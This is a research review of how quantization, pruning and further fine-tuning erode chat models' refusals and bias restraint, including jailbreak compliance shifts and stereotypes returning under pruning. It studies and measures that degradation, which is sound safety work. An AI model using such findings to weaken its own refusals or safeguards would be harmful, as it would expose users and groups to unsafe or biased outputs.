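In *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, Kaya (2026) notes that Wu and colleagues found that quantization affects some kinds of decision more than others. The encoder's decisions were more fragile on questions unlike those in its training. Grouped 4-bit rounding flipped 4.3% of its decisions on familiar kinds of question and 21.4% on 800 questions from public benchmarks of knowledge and common sense. Only 4% of the familiar questions had a margin below 1, compared with 59% of the benchmark questions.

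Another of Khan and Tiwari's results makes it harder to attribute this to training coverage. They also held out 273 questions in a format the model had never seen. Deleting eight layers flipped the model's decisions on 2.2% of those questions, compared with 2.5% of the familiar ones and 24.2% of the public ones. A lack of training on a format did not by itself make decisions fragile. The public questions differed in being very hard for this model, which answered 37% of them correctly.

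Difficulty had the same effect on the reward models. Quantization flipped as many as 12 to 13% of preferences on pairs written to mislead a judge, but only a low single-digit percentage on easy conversations. Jang and colleagues found that 4-bit weights mostly made an agent repeat its existing mistakes more often. Gemma-4-31B's calls to nonexistent tools rose from 649 to 1,646, and only 0.18% of the later calls named a tool that the original model had never invented. Thin margins would explain this, because a model that already makes a mistake now and then scores that mistake close to the correct choice. But another Gemma model's rate started at nearly the same level (19.3%) and rose only to 23.1%, a change too small to be statistically significant, and Jang and colleagues did not measure the margins.

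Razan and Shivam (2026) report a more direct result for refusals in *A First-Order Theory of Decision Flips under Post-Training Quantization*. They measured margins at the first token of the answer, and according to Kaya, the refusals that broke were the ones that had the smallest margins in the original model. They also found that random noise in the weights predicted too few flips.

None of these results says why a margin was thin, and too little alignment training is only one possible cause.

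### Is rounding error really noise?

The formula Φ(−m/s) assumes that a perturbation is equally likely to raise or lower the margin. Felicio's results agree with this for ordinary next-token choices. Where the margin was small, compression lowered it about as often as it raised it, and the median share of downward shifts across 372 altered copies was 50.4%. But refusals are a tiny and unusual part of what a model writes, so their margins could all shift in the same direction without noticeably changing that figure.

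Kaya tested this with three chat models of 3 to 4 billion parameters, in two settings. In the first, Kaya gave the model a harmful request and the first eight tokens of a compliant reply, to see whether it would continue complying. In the second, the model received a jailbreak prompt and wrote the reply from the start. A separate language model judged whether each reply did what the prompt asked.

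Two of the three 4-bit copies shifted, in opposite directions. Qwen2.5-3B continued into harmful content 24.2% of the time, up from 18.0%. Llama-3.2-3B complied with 34.8% of the jailbreak prompts, down from 45.0%. The third, Qwen3-4B, showed no significant shift in either setting.

To find out whether any disturbance of that size would have done the same, Kaya built altered copies of the model without quantizing them. Kaya first calculated each weight's rounding error, the difference between its 4-bit and original values. Three copies had the same errors in shuffled order, and three had random noise of equal size. One, the mirror copy, had every error reversed, so a weight that quantization had rounded up went down by the same amount.

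| Average shift in compliance (points) | Qwen2.5-3B, reply already begun | Llama-3.2-3B, jailbreak prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 4-bit copy | +6.2 | −10.3 |
| Six shuffled or random copies | +0.4 | −1.1 |
| Mirror copy | −3.0 | +3.7 |

The estimates for the shuffled and random copies averaged close to zero. Reversing the errors reversed the sign of both estimates. Neither reversed-error estimate clearly differs from zero by itself, but each clearly differs from its 4-bit counterpart. Copies with half and twice the real error fell roughly on a straight line with the others. Kaya concludes that the direction of each shift depends on the particular pattern of rounding, not the size of the disturbance.

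The evidence is stronger for Qwen than for Llama. Llama's three shuffled copies averaged −4.8 points and its three random copies +2.5, so the two groups partly cancel in their joint average, which is near zero. The shuffled copies alone reproduced almost half of the real shift. The sizes of the shifts are also uncertain. Based on human labels, Qwen's shift was 19.4 points (interval 6 to 33), three times the automatic judge's figure, and Kaya was the only human annotator.

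Other ways of storing the same models' weights in 4 bits gave different results. AWQ, which uses sample text to choose the rounding, reproduced Qwen's shift but not Llama's. Q4_K_M, a popular format for personal computers, shifted neither model, although it changed the judge's verdict on 15.8% and 11.5% of the prompts. Even 8-bit copies, whose refusal rates did not change significantly, changed the verdict on 3 to 10% of prompts when the reply was already begun. Much of quantization's effect on individual answers therefore looks like noise, but some copies also shift in one direction overall.

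That push is b in the linear formula. It can be negative for refusals, as in Qwen, or positive, as in Llama. Llama's 4-bit copy also refused 5.7 points more of the harmless requests written in the style of a jailbreak, as expected if the rounding had moved a whole family of prompts towards refusal without making the model better at distinguishing harmful prompts from harmless ones.

An answer still flips when the shift exceeds its margin, so a wider margin is safer if the shifts are equal. If b is the same for every category, the heavily trained ones still hold up better. If b differs between categories, the order can reverse. Suppose a rounding pattern lowers the margins of a heavily trained category from 2 to 0.5 and raises those of a lightly trained one from 1 to 1.5. With noise of 1, the heavily trained category then loses 31% of its refusals and the lightly trained one loses 7%.

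Kaya did not compare categories or measure margins or training emphasis, so the study doesn't show how much b varies between groups or types of harm. Xu and colleagues' results suggest that the location of the error matters. They quantized the model's cache of intermediate results for earlier tokens, rather than its weights, and found that whether refusals collapsed depended on whether the channels that carry refusal overlap with those that hold unusually large values. Mistral-7B lost 15.2% of its refusals while its ability to predict text got only 3% worse. If refusals about two groups use partly different channels, the same rounding could damage refusals about only one of them, regardless of how each was trained.

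A ranking of categories from a single 4-bit copy could therefore reflect how that copy was rounded. Testing several quantization methods on the same model would help, as would using Kaya's mirror copies. Averaging a category's losses over a real copy and its mirror largely cancels a push in one direction, while the protection that a wider margin gives should remain in both.

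## Which groups' answers change when weights are rounded

Changes in answers that cancel out in an average bias score can still affect some groups more than others. Hua and colleagues tested ten chat models, from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, on 13 datasets about social bias. They compared each model with five quantized versions, one 8-bit and four 4-bit versions made by different methods, for 50 in total. The main study measured how stable the answers were, but not how much alignment training had addressed each group. A smaller experiment did change the training, and it comes closest to showing that preference training protects an answer from rounding.

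### Flips beneath flat averages

On nine of the datasets, the models chose from fixed options. Hua and colleagues scored each option by the geometric mean of its tokens' probabilities and took the highest-scoring option as the model's answer. On the other four, the models wrote text, which the safety classifier LLaMA Guard 3 classified as harmful or harmless.

Even where the average bias score did not change significantly, up to 21% of answers flipped between biased and unbiased. That maximum comes from FMT10K, a set of multi-turn conversations, and depends on the classifier. When a graduate student checked 200 pairs of answers from other datasets by hand, only 64% of the changes that LLaMA Guard had reported were real. The rates of 13 to 14% on BBQ and on a word-association test are more reliable because measuring them doesn't require a classifier.

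Uncertain answers flipped 3 to 11 times as often as confident ones. Hua and colleagues measured uncertainty by the entropy of the option scores, scaled so that 0 means the model is sure of one option and 1 means all options are equally likely.

| Dataset | Flips, entropy above 0.66 | Flips, 0.33 to 0.66 | Flips, below 0.33 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BBQ, ambiguous items | 21% | 12% | 6% |
| BiasLens-Choices (role-play questions) | 18% | 6% | 0% |
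| StereoSet (choosing the next sentence) | 11% | 2% | 1% |

Rounding to 8 bits significantly changed about 2% of the bias scores, while the 4-bit methods changed 9 to 13%. Larger models were not consistently steadier. Within the Qwen 2.5 family, the 14-billion-parameter model was no steadier than much smaller ones. The margin account predicts the link with uncertainty, but doesn't explain why a model's uncertainty differed between groups.

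### Swings for single groups

The two most striking group results in the study come from different models, although the paper's introduction places them in the same one. Biased answers about short people fell by 14.1 points in a 4-bit version of Qwen 2.5 14B, and biased answers about men rose by 18.6 points in a 4-bit version of Qwen 2.5 0.5B. Both figures are net changes on BBQ, meaning the share of questions whose answers flipped towards bias minus the share whose answers flipped away from it.

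The figure for short people is uncertain because it rests on only 64 questions, so 14.1 points is a net change of nine answers. Across this model's five quantized versions, about 26% of the answers to these questions flipped, or roughly 17 per version. If each flip were equally likely to go either way, a net change of nine would happen a few times in a hundred. Hua and colleagues also selected extremes from 50 quantized models and many groups, which makes them more likely to report a change this large that arose by chance.

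The rise for men is much less likely to be due to chance, because it is based on 732 questions. But biased answers about women rose by 17.0 points in the same quantized model, so rounding seems to have made that model more stereotyped on gender questions generally, not just those about men. Across all 50 versions, the net change was only +1.6 points for men and −1.1 points for short people.

Within one model, bias can also fall for some groups and rise for others. Averaged over Qwen 2.5 14B's five versions, biased answers about short people fell by 10.3 points, but those about men rose by 7 points and those about Nigerians by 11 (on only 40 questions). The size of a group's change can also vary between versions of one model. In LLaMA 3.2 1B, biased answers about pansexual people fell by 28.6 points under one 4-bit method and by an average of 10.0 across all five versions. Every version had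 the same alignment training, so training alone cannot explain that difference.

### Making a model surer on purpose

To test whether uncertainty causes flips, Hua and colleagues trained Qwen 2.5 0.5B on half of 5,322 ambiguous BBQ questions about six groups and kept the other half for testing. In each training pair, the preferred answer was that the text doesn't say, and the rejected answer was the stereotype.

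One copy of the model learned from these pairs through SimPO (simple preference optimization), a relative of DPO that minimises

loss = −log σ(β(p − r) − γ)

Here p and r are the average log-probabilities per token of the preferred and rejected answers, σ is again the logistic function, and the researchers set the constants β and γ to 2 and 1. The push from each pair is proportional to σ(γ − β(p − r)). This factor is 0.73 when p and r are equal, 0.5 when p is higher by 0.5, and 0.05 when p is higher by 2. Another copy had the opposite training, which maximised the entropy between the two answers and so drove them towards equal probability.

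Training one copy of the model with SimPO lowered its uncertainty, while training the other to maximise entropy raised it. After simple rounding to 4 bits, answers flipped more often the more training had raised the entropy, and also where the average probability of the chosen answer's tokens had fallen. Hua and colleagues plot these relationships but give no flip rates for the two copies, so the direction of the effect is clearer than its size.

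This is good evidence that preference training can make a model's answers more resistant to rounding, though the conditions were favourable. The quantity p − r is the right answer's lead over the stereotype, measured with the same per-token score that determines which option counts as the model's answer. SimPO therefore trained almost exactly the margin that the test depended on. Preference training on long written refusals may have much less effect on the few tokens that determine whether a model refuses. The entropy-maximised copy is also less informative than the SimPO copy, because nearly any disturbance can change which of two answers scores higher when their scores are almost equal.

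The experiment used one very small model and one benchmark. BBQ generates its questions from templates, so the test questions may have closely resembled the training ones. Hua and colleagues acknowledge that the extra training may have changed more than uncertainty. Most importantly for the claim about emphasis, they trained on all six groups together and did not test whether giving one group more examples than another made its answers steadier.

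### Steady answers that were probably wrong

The flip rates that Hua and colleagues used to choose the six groups fit poorly with the claim about emphasis. In Qwen 2.5 0.5B, simple 4-bit rounding flipped 12.3% of answers about men, 10.5% about women and 7.1% about transgender women. It flipped only 2.2% of answers about people who are not old, 1.8% about disabled people and 1.5% about old people. The researchers chose the groups with the highest and lowest flip rates, so the gap is larger than a typical one.

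Wang and colleagues counted mentions of three attributes in Olmo 3's safety data and found the most for gender and the fewest for disability. Qwen's alignment data are closed, but if they have a similar balance, answers about the better-covered attribute were about six times as likely to flip. The exact rates are uncertain because another table in the same paper gives 35.0% for women and 39.1% for men, apparently for the same model and rounding method. Both sets of figures put gender far above age and disability.

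However, the steady answers were probably wrong, since the models gave almost no probability to "unknown" on BBQ. Their typical entropy was about 0.63, the value for a three-option question when two options are equally likely and the third has no chance (ln 2 ÷ ln 3 = 0.63). A near-tie between the two people would make an answer easy to flip. A steadier answer would come from a clear preference for one of them, which is a mistake whether it follows the stereotype or reverses it. The low flip rates for age and disability are therefore a counterexample to the idea that steadiness reveals heavy training, but they are weak evidence of how well restraint learned in training survives.

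On another dataset, SocialStigmaQA, the better answers rarely changed because the models were confident in them. One of its questions is whether a parent should stop their children visiting a household where someone has autism. The models chose the "can't tell" type of answer with near certainty, and fewer than 1% of their answers flipped.

Rounding can make a model's most common answer more common, whether or not it is a good answer. Kurtskhalia (2026), in *Quantization Amplifies Determinism, Not Bias*, asked Qwen3-8B 20 times for a car brand suited to someone who can only charge at public stations. The original model named Tesla 13 times, and the 4-bit version named it every time. This was the largest shift among 96 scenarios. Answers in most of the others barely changed, and the 14- and 32-billion-parameter models showed no such narrowing. Kurtskhalia found no shift towards stereotypes,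 but tested countries and car brands rather than demographic groups.

Hua and colleagues' scoring method may partly explain why "unknown" is nearly absent from their BBQ results. Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models*, tested Llama-3.2-1B, one of Hua and colleagues' ten models. The unquantized model chose "unknown" on 0.6% of ambiguous BBQ items when they scored the text of each option, much as Hua and colleagues did, and on 47.8% when it had to pick a letter from a list.

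### Loss of restraint at five precision levels

In *Quantization Undoes Alignment*, Rath and Maliakkal (2026) had Qwen2.5-7B, Mistral-7B and the smaller Phi-3.5-mini answer 12,148 ambiguous BBQ items by letter, five times each at 16, 8, 6, 4 and 3 bits. These models chose "unknown" far more often to begin with, averaging 76% at 16 bits, and this fell to 63% at 3 bits. The average stereotype reliance score, the share of valid answers that pick the stereotyped group, rose from 0.175 to 0.242.

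Rath and Maliakkal then tracked the items on which a model had never picked the stereotype in five attempts at 16 bits. The table shows the share of these items on which the model picked the stereotype at least once after rounding.

| Model | 8 bits | 6 bits | 4 bits | 3 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5-mini | 0.5% | 1.3% | 3.4% | 21.1% |
| Mistral-7B | 0.9% | 0.9% | 5.6% | 17.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.1% | 0.3% | 2.2% | 6.0% |

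The smallest figures could be sampling variation, because the study reports no second 16-bit run for comparison. Most of the damage occurred between 4 and 3 bits, and in Phi it affected much more than restraint. Phi's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, rose by 83% at 3 bits. Mistral's rose by only 10%, which makes it a clearer case of bias growing faster than general damage.

Rounding seems to disrupt both stereotyped answers and restraint in Rath and Maliakkal's data, although they argue that it selectively damages the ability to withhold judgment, so a model falls back on stereotypes from pretraining. On items where the models had nearly always picked the stereotype, the stereotype reliance score fell from 0.958 to 0.706 at 3 bits. On items where they had never picked it, the score rose from zero to between 0.055 and 0.195, depending on the model, so restraint held up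 better than stereotyping. Average bias still rose because the items where the models had never picked the stereotype made up 71 to 92% of the total.

The study covered age, gender identity, race, religion and socioeconomic status. The stereotype reliance score rose most for socioeconomic status, by 0.098 between 16 and 3 bits. The overall rise was 0.067, so the other four categories must have averaged about 0.06. Rath and Maliakkal suggest that stereotypes about wealth and poverty are deeply embedded in pretraining text. The result could also be explained by alignment training that included few examples about class. Rath and Maliakkal did not examine any training data, however, and Wang and colleagues did not count examples about class in Olmo 3.

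Starting scores may matter too, because a model that answers at random scores about 0.333, and a category that starts low has further to drift toward that value. Without the starting score for each category, it is hard to tell how much of the 0.098 reflects this drift, or whether the model also lost the largest fraction of its restraint in the socioeconomic status category.

### Whether the order of categories holds

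Marcuzzi, Ning and colleagues (2025), in *How Quantization Shapes Bias in Large Language Models*, reached a less worrying conclusion about gender, race and religion. They tested four models under seven quantization settings. Two were reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Quantization largely preserved the order of the three categories on stereotyping, toxicity and sentiment.

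This is compatible with Rath and Maliakkal's result, because the comparison did not include socioeconomic status, the category that fared worst in their study. Since the order ranks categories by level, it could also stay the same even if one category lost far more than another.

Something like this may have happened on BBQ, the main exception in Marcuzzi and colleagues' results. Quantization raised the bias score for religion in the reasoning models, and for religion and gender in the other models. Race held up better. In Olmo 3's safety data, race ranks above gender on the stricter counts but is mentioned less often, so whether the result fits the claim about emphasis depends on the counting method. Marcuzzi and colleagues did not measure training coverage, and Wang and colleagues did not count religion.

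Results also varied widely by model and quantization method. On a scale where 100 means every answer follows the stereotype, LLaMA-3.1-8B's score on ambiguous BBQ items rose from 3.8 to 7.0 at 4 bits and to 13.0 at 3 bits with AWQ. With 4-bit weights and 8-bit activations (the intermediate values the model computes), the score fell to 2.3. Qwen2.5-14B stayed between 1.6 and 3.0 under every setting. The 3-bit LLaMA also lost about 20 percentage points on a general knowledge test, so the rise in its bias score was part of much wider damage.

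In an older study, *Beyond Perplexity*, Xu, Gupta and colleagues (2024) quantized LLaMA-2-13B, which serves as a control because it had only been pretrained and had no alignment training to lose. Its BBQ bias score for age rose by 9.4 points with an 8-bit method and by 10.6 with a 4-bit one, while its score for the combination of race and gender fell by 1.2 and 1.5 points. Large differences between categories can therefore arise from pretraining, the benchmark and the rounding alone, and a similar gap in an aligned model might have the same origin.

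*Fair-GPTQ* (Proskurina, Metzler and Velcin, 2025), which proposes a way of rounding that penalises bias, also reports a 14.2-point rise for questions about Sikhs, based on the same study. These questions come from the UnQover benchmark and likewise lack the information needed to answer them. It is unclear which rounding method produced this rise, because *Fair-GPTQ* attributes its whole chart to GPTQ, a 4-bit method, but the chart includes the 9.4-point rise for age, which Xu and colleagues attribute to LLM.int8(), an 8-bit method.

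Age had one of the largest rises in LLaMA-2-13B, while answers about old people were among the steadiest in Qwen 2.5 0.5B. The two studies used different measures, but there is little sign that groups rank in the same order of fragility in every model.

### Changes produced by the measurement

Abbas and colleagues describe the measured effect of quantization as the true change plus any change in the measuring instrument's error. An error that is the same before and after quantization can shrink an effect but cannot create one. Error can create a false difference between categories only if quantization changes it more for some categories than for others.

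The scoring method can affect which groups appear fragile. Abbas and colleagues tested eight models with fewer than 2 billion parameters in 8-bit and 4-bit form, and scored the same questions both by the text of the options and by their letters. The two methods' estimates of quantization's effect had a correlation of only 0.10, whereas noise alone would have lowered it only to about 0.77. Hua and colleagues scored text and Rath and Maliakkal scored letters, so their studies could disagree about which groups are fragile just because of the scoring.

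One cause is that models choose options partly by their position in the list. Rounding to 4 bits changed how often each of the eight models chose the first option, by up to 11 percentage points. If "unknown" comes first more often in one category's questions, the model's restraint in that category will seem to change even if it treats every group alike. Abbas and colleagues removed this problem by averaging over all orders of the options, but the two scoring methods still disagreed.

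They also found that answers under LLM.int8() depend on which questions the computer processes together. Rearranging these batches changed 0.8 to 6.4% of the choices, which in some models was as many as quantization changed. Batching had little effect under a 4-bit method that leaves activations unrounded. Batching is unlikely to explain Xu and colleagues' 9.4-point rise for age, because a 4-bit method that also leaves activations unrounded gave a similar figure. But it could easily account for their 1.2-point fall for race and gender.

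Marcuzzi and colleagues removed refusals and empty answers before scoring, although quantized models failed to answer more often. This discards some of the behaviour that matters to a study of trained restraint. If models refuse outright more often on questions about religion than on questions about gender, the religion score is also based on fewer and less typical answers. Rath and Maliakkal do not report how many answers they could not parse at each precision level.

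A model can also give fewer biased answers because it says "unknown" more often, even when the text supplies the answer. Paxton, Wuraola and Thakker (2026), in *Effects of Model Scale and Quantization on Social Bias and Abstention*, tested for this with BBQ questions whose answers are in the text. Of 50 quantized models, 26 gave fewer biased answers than their originals, and 20 of those 26 also said "unknown" more often when they should have answered. The clearest case was an 8-bit version of SmolLM2 1.7B, whose biased answers fell by 15.1 percentage points while its unwarranted "unknown" answers rose by 16.0. This happened in all 11 BBQ categories, which suggests a general shift towards "unknown" rather than a change in how the model treats any particular group.

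The wording of the prompt also affected these results. Paxton and colleagues used five versions, and biased answers changed in the same direction under all five in only 14 of the 50 quantized models. SmolLM2 1.7B was one of these, but its biased answers fell by between 3 and 32 points depending on the prompt. Differences between categories can be much smaller than that. In a 4-bit version of Gemma-3 1B, biased answers rose by 3.0 points for race combined with socioeconomic status and fell by 1.2 points for physical appearance, and a different prompt might reverse that gap.

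## Which bias categories return when weights are removed

Pruning deletes some weights entirely, so the behaviours it weakens may depend on how the method selects those weights. The pruning studies below report the bias categories in which safety behaviour weakened, but not how many alignment examples each category had in training.

### How a pruning method chooses weights

Random pruning deletes weights regardless of their size, while magnitude pruning deletes the weights closest to zero, on the assumption that they matter least. *A Simple and Effective Pruning Approach for Large Language Models* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2023) uses a neuron with two inputs to show how this assumption can fail. Suppose the neuron's weights are 0.1 and 0.5, and their inputs are typically 20 and 1, respectively. The smaller weight then adds 2 to the output and the larger one adds only 0.5, so magnitude pruning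 would delete the weight that matters more.

Their alternative is Wanda (short for "weights and activations"), which gives each weight a score:

importance = |W_ij| × ‖X_j‖

W_ij is the weight that connects input j to output i. ‖X_j‖ is the size of input j, calculated as the square root of the sum of its squared values across a sample of text, usually 128 passages of ordinary web text. For each output, Wanda deletes the lowest-scoring weights, up to a chosen share, without retraining.

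Wanda could remove weights needed for a behaviour that ordinary text rarely calls for. In *Weight Pruning Amplifies Bias* (2026), Rath and Maliakkal used 2,048-token passages totalling about 262,000 tokens. Over that many tokens, an input that equals 1 on every token has a size of 512, while an input that equals 10 on just 100 tokens and zero elsewhere has a size of 100. A weight on the second input must therefore be about five times as large to get the same score. If the second input matters only when a question about two people has no answer, Wanda could delete its weights with almost no effect on how well the model predicts web text.

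### Stereotypes return while perplexity barely moves

Rath and Maliakkal pruned Gemma-2-9B, Mistral-7B and Phi-3.5-mini with all three methods, deleting 10, 30, 50 or 70% of the weights in the main layers. They ran each version five times, with a different random seed each time, on the 12,148 ambiguous BBQ questions from their quantization study.

The most striking result came from removing half of Mistral's weights with Wanda. Perplexity rose by only 3.5%, from 4.37 to 4.52, but the stereotype reliance score rose by 83.7%, from 0.282 to 0.519. Magnitude pruning raised perplexity more, to 6.29, and the stereotype score less, to 0.411, so a developer who compared the two pruned versions on perplexity alone would have chosen the more biased one.

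Random guessing would score about 0.333, so the Wanda version was picking stereotypes, not answering at random. It picked a stereotype at least once on 41% of the questions where the original model never had. Rounding the original model to 3 bits led to this on only 18% of such questions, even though it raised perplexity more. *Pruning for Efficiency, Paying in Fairness* (2026) mentions two other direct comparisons that found pruning riskier than quantization.

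When Wanda deleted 70% of the weights, Mistral's score fell back to 0.405, and the model answered "unknown" 26.5% of the time, compared with 60.5% before pruning. These figures imply that stereotypes made up about 71% of the original model's answers that named a person, but only 55% of the pruned model's. The same calculation gives 50% for the pruned Gemma and 52% for the pruned Phi. At this level, the models had lost most of their tendency to answer "unknown", but when they named a person, they chose between the two almost at random. Rath and Maliakkal stress that 48 to 59% of previously unbiased questions drew a stereotype at 70%. A model that guessed at random on each of five attempts would give at least one stereotyped answer on 87% of questions.

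### Level and loss by category

For Mistral at 50%, the categories compare as follows.

| Category | Score before | Score after Wanda | Rise in points | Ratio | Rise in log-odds | Share of non-stereotyped answers lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 0.446 | 0.617 | 17.1 | 1.38 | 0.69 | 31% |
| Gender identity | 0.290 | 0.501 | 21.1 | 1.73 | 0.90 | 30% |
| Race | 0.181 | 0.427 | 24.6 | 2.36 | 1.22 | 30% |
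| Religion | 0.211 | 0.463 | 25.2 | 2.19 | 1.17 | 32% |
| Socioeconomic status | 0.284 | 0.585 | 30.1 | 2.06 | 1.27 | 42% |

After pruning, Mistral does best on race and worst on age. Yet age loses least, and race loses more than both age and gender, whether the loss is measured in points, as a ratio or in log-odds. Race still ends best because it started from a much better position, so someone who looked only at the pruned model might wrongly conclude that Mistral's restraint about race was the most robust.

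It is also too early to conclude that restraint about age holds up well. In the quantization study, Rath and Maliakkal found that most questions drew the stereotype on all five attempts or on none. If that also holds here, the scores are roughly counts of questions, and a score can rise only when a question that was free of the stereotype starts to draw it. Age had fewer such questions to begin with. The last column adjusts for this, and on that measure age, gender, race and religion all lose about the same share of their stereotype-free questions, while socioeconomic status stands out.

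Socioeconomic status also fared worst under quantization, but the two studies share their questions and two of their models, so they are hardly independent. Magnitude pruning gave a different result, raising Mistral's score by 14.6 to 15.4 points in every category except age, where it rose 4.7. Measured in log-odds, restraint then weakened less for socioeconomic status than for race, religion or gender. Restraint about socioeconomic status may therefore look especially weak in the table because of which weights Wanda removes, or because Wanda damaged restraint more overall.

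### Gemma, Phi and random deletion

When Wanda pruning removed half of Gemma's weights, the model's average stereotype reliance score stayed at 0.065 and no category moved by more than 1.5 points. Its perplexity rose by 46.5%, far more than Mistral's. Phi's perplexity rose by 27.6%, and its average score fell slightly, from 0.149 to 0.144. Magnitude pruning, a cruder method, raised Phi's score to about 0.34 at the same pruning level. Rath and Maliakkal conclude that smarter pruning is more dangerous because it preserves fluency while eroding alignment, but at 50% pruning only Mistral fits that description.

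Small changes at low rates can also look large in log-odds. Gemma's score on gender identity rose from 0.006 to 0.016, one percentage point, or roughly 28 more questions out of 2,836. That is a rise of 0.99 in log-odds, slightly more than the log-odds rise for Mistral, whose score in the same category rose 21 points.

The contrast between the models may be due to margin. Gemma originally answered "unknown" 93% of the time and Mistral only 60.5%, so more of Mistral's correct answers may have been close calls. But Rath and Maliakkal did not measure margins, and Gemma was less steady in a different test. In *Debias-SparseGPT*, Proskurina, Metzler and colleagues (2026) used Wanda to delete one in every four weights, with sentences about stereotypes as the sample text. Gemma's rate of correct "unknown" answers on BBQ fell from 90.8% to 82.8%, about as much as Mistral's, which fell from 71.7% to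 62.9%.

Random pruning at 50% raised perplexity to between about 98,000 and 48 million, and every category in every model scored between 0.313 and 0.341. Because the scores ended so close together, ranking the categories by loss can give a convincing but meaningless result. Gemma's score rose more on gender (31 points) than on age (13 points) only because gender had started closer to zero. Mistral's score on age even improved, from 0.446 to 0.326, although the model could no longer produce sensible text.

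### Rare examples in image models

The idea that pruning sacrifices rare cases comes largely from image recognition. For *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?* (2019), Hooker, Courville and colleagues trained 30 networks at each level of pruning on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Deleting 90% of the weights lowered overall accuracy from 76.7% to 72.6%, but accuracy on 637 classes changed by significantly more or less than the average.

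They also identified the images for which the pruned networks' most common answer differed from the unpruned networks'. Even before pruning, the networks classified only about 40% of these images correctly, compared with 77% of all test images. In a sample reviewed by 85 people, the reviewers judged that 44% of the affected images required fine distinctions, such as between two kinds of crab, compared with 9% of the others. They judged that 20% of the affected images had wrong or inadequate labels, compared with 9% of the others. Difficulty and poor labels could therefore explain much of the fragility, even if the images are not rare.

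In the study, networks with 30% of their weights removed had the same accuracy (76.46%) as networks quantized with one 8-bit method, but pruning significantly affected only 68 classes, compared with 119 for quantization. The study is often cited as evidence that pruning affects classes less evenly than quantization, but that comparison relies on heavily pruned networks, which had lost much more accuracy than the 8-bit ones.

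In *Characterising Bias in Compressed Models* (2020), Hooker, Moorosi and colleagues tested whether pruning does more harm to demographic groups that are rare in the training data. Their networks judged whether a celebrity in a photograph was blond. Blond men made up 0.85% of the training images and blond women 14%. After the researchers pruned 95% of the weights, the networks wrongly called men blond 49.5% more often than before, and women 6.3% more often. They concluded that compression sacrifices performance on infrequent attributes.

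However, those errors concern men who are not blond. The rate at which the networks failed to recognise blond men, the rare group, rose from 63% to about 68%, a relative increase of only 8.4%. For blond women, the common group, it rose from 19% to about 27%, a relative increase of 40%. The networks still failed far more often on blond men, but their performance worsened more on blond women, much as Mistral's worsened more on race than on age.

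Tran, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Pruning has a disparate impact on model accuracy*, offer a mathematical reason to expect the opposite. They show that pruning can raise a group's average error, as measured by the training loss, by at most

‖g‖ × d + ½ × λ × d²

plus smaller terms. Here d is the distance between the original and pruned weights. The gradient norm ‖g‖ measures how steeply the group's error changes as the weights change, and λ measures how sharply that slope itself changes.

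Group size affects the gradient norm, g. Training settles where the gradients of all the examples sum to zero. With 900 examples from one group and 100 from another, the smaller group's average gradient must be nine times as large to balance the larger group's. The margin affects λ. For a yes-or-no classifier, the limit on λ includes the term p(1 − p), where p is the predicted probability. This term is 0.25 for a 50% prediction and about 0.05 for a 95% prediction, so the limit allows more damage when predictions are closer to 50%.

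Tran and colleagues found this pattern in networks that classify faces by ethnicity. As pruning increased, accuracy held steady or rose for White faces, which made up 42% of the data, and fell sharply for the "Others" group, which made up 7%. But that group combines people of many origins, which may make it hard to recognise for reasons other than its size. The formula also gives only an upper limit, so a group with a large gradient norm need not lose more accuracy.

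### Rare in pretraining or rare in alignment?

If rarity does make a behaviour fragile in language models, it could be rarity in the pretraining text or in the alignment data. Wu, Semenova and colleagues (2026), in *The Asymmetric Harms of LLM Compression*, provide evidence against the pretraining explanation. They asked three models factual questions about subjects of differing popularity, measured by Wikipedia page views, before and after quantization and pruning. The models kept a larger fraction of their original accuracy on obscure subjects than on famous ones in 104 of 105 comparisons on one benchmark and 82 of 105 on another. Page views are only a rough guide to how often a subject appears in pretraining, and some correct answers about obscure subjects may have been guesses that survive compression. Still, if pruning mainly erased what was rare in pretraining, the models should have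 lost a larger fraction of their accuracy on obscure subjects.

Rarity in alignment data is the better explanation, at least for why restraint can disappear before fluency. A model learns to decline such questions mostly during alignment training, and the balance of pulls that Tran and colleagues describe applies to the data on which training ended. That argument applies only loosely here, because alignment training usually stops before the pulls cancel out.

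It does not explain the order of the categories, though. Mistral's alignment data are not public, and even the counts for Olmo 3 do not settle the order of race and gender, and they omit age, religion and class.

The results also depend on the sample text used for pruning. Proskurina and colleagues deleted two of every four weights in Qwen2.5-7B with a method designed to preserve how the model treats paired sentences about different groups. When the sample pairs were about gender, the pruned model correctly declined to answer 34.5% of questions about religion, compared with 57.7% when the pairs were about religion, even though its alignment training was the same. The religion pairs also gave better results than the gender pairs on gender questions (58.5% against 55.5%), so sampling pairs about a category did not always protect that category best.

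How training distributes a behaviour across the network may matter as much as the number of training examples. *Alignment-Constrained Dynamic Pruning for LLMs* (2025) reports refusal rates up to 50% higher when a pruning method spares the parts of a model that are critical for alignment. In *Addition by Subtraction*, Dashtbani and Dmitrienko (2026) instead changed the training, gradually removing the neurons on which safety depended most while preference training re-established the safe behaviour through other parts of the model. The resulting models were much more resistant to attacks that prune safety-critical neurons. Restraint in a bias category with few training examples could therefore survive pruning better than restraint in a category with many, if it is spread across more neurons.

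## Which harm categories lose their refusals after further fine-tuning

Unlike rounding and pruning, further fine-tuning trains a model on new examples, and it can weaken refusals even when all of those examples are harmless. Most studies of this effect measure how many refusals a model loses, and some break the losses down by type of harm, but they don't examine the model's alignment data. Two experiments deliberately vary the alignment data, but both pool their results across all types of harm.

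### How harmless examples weaken refusals

Training on harmless examples doesn't reinforce a model's earlier refusals. If some of the weights that produce refusals also help to summarise meetings, for example, training on summaries adjusts those weights to improve the summaries.

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, suggested two ways further fine-tuning could weaken refusals. New learning may overwrite old learning, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Helpfulness and harmlessness may also conflict, so that practice at answering harmless questions makes a model more willing to answer harmful ones.

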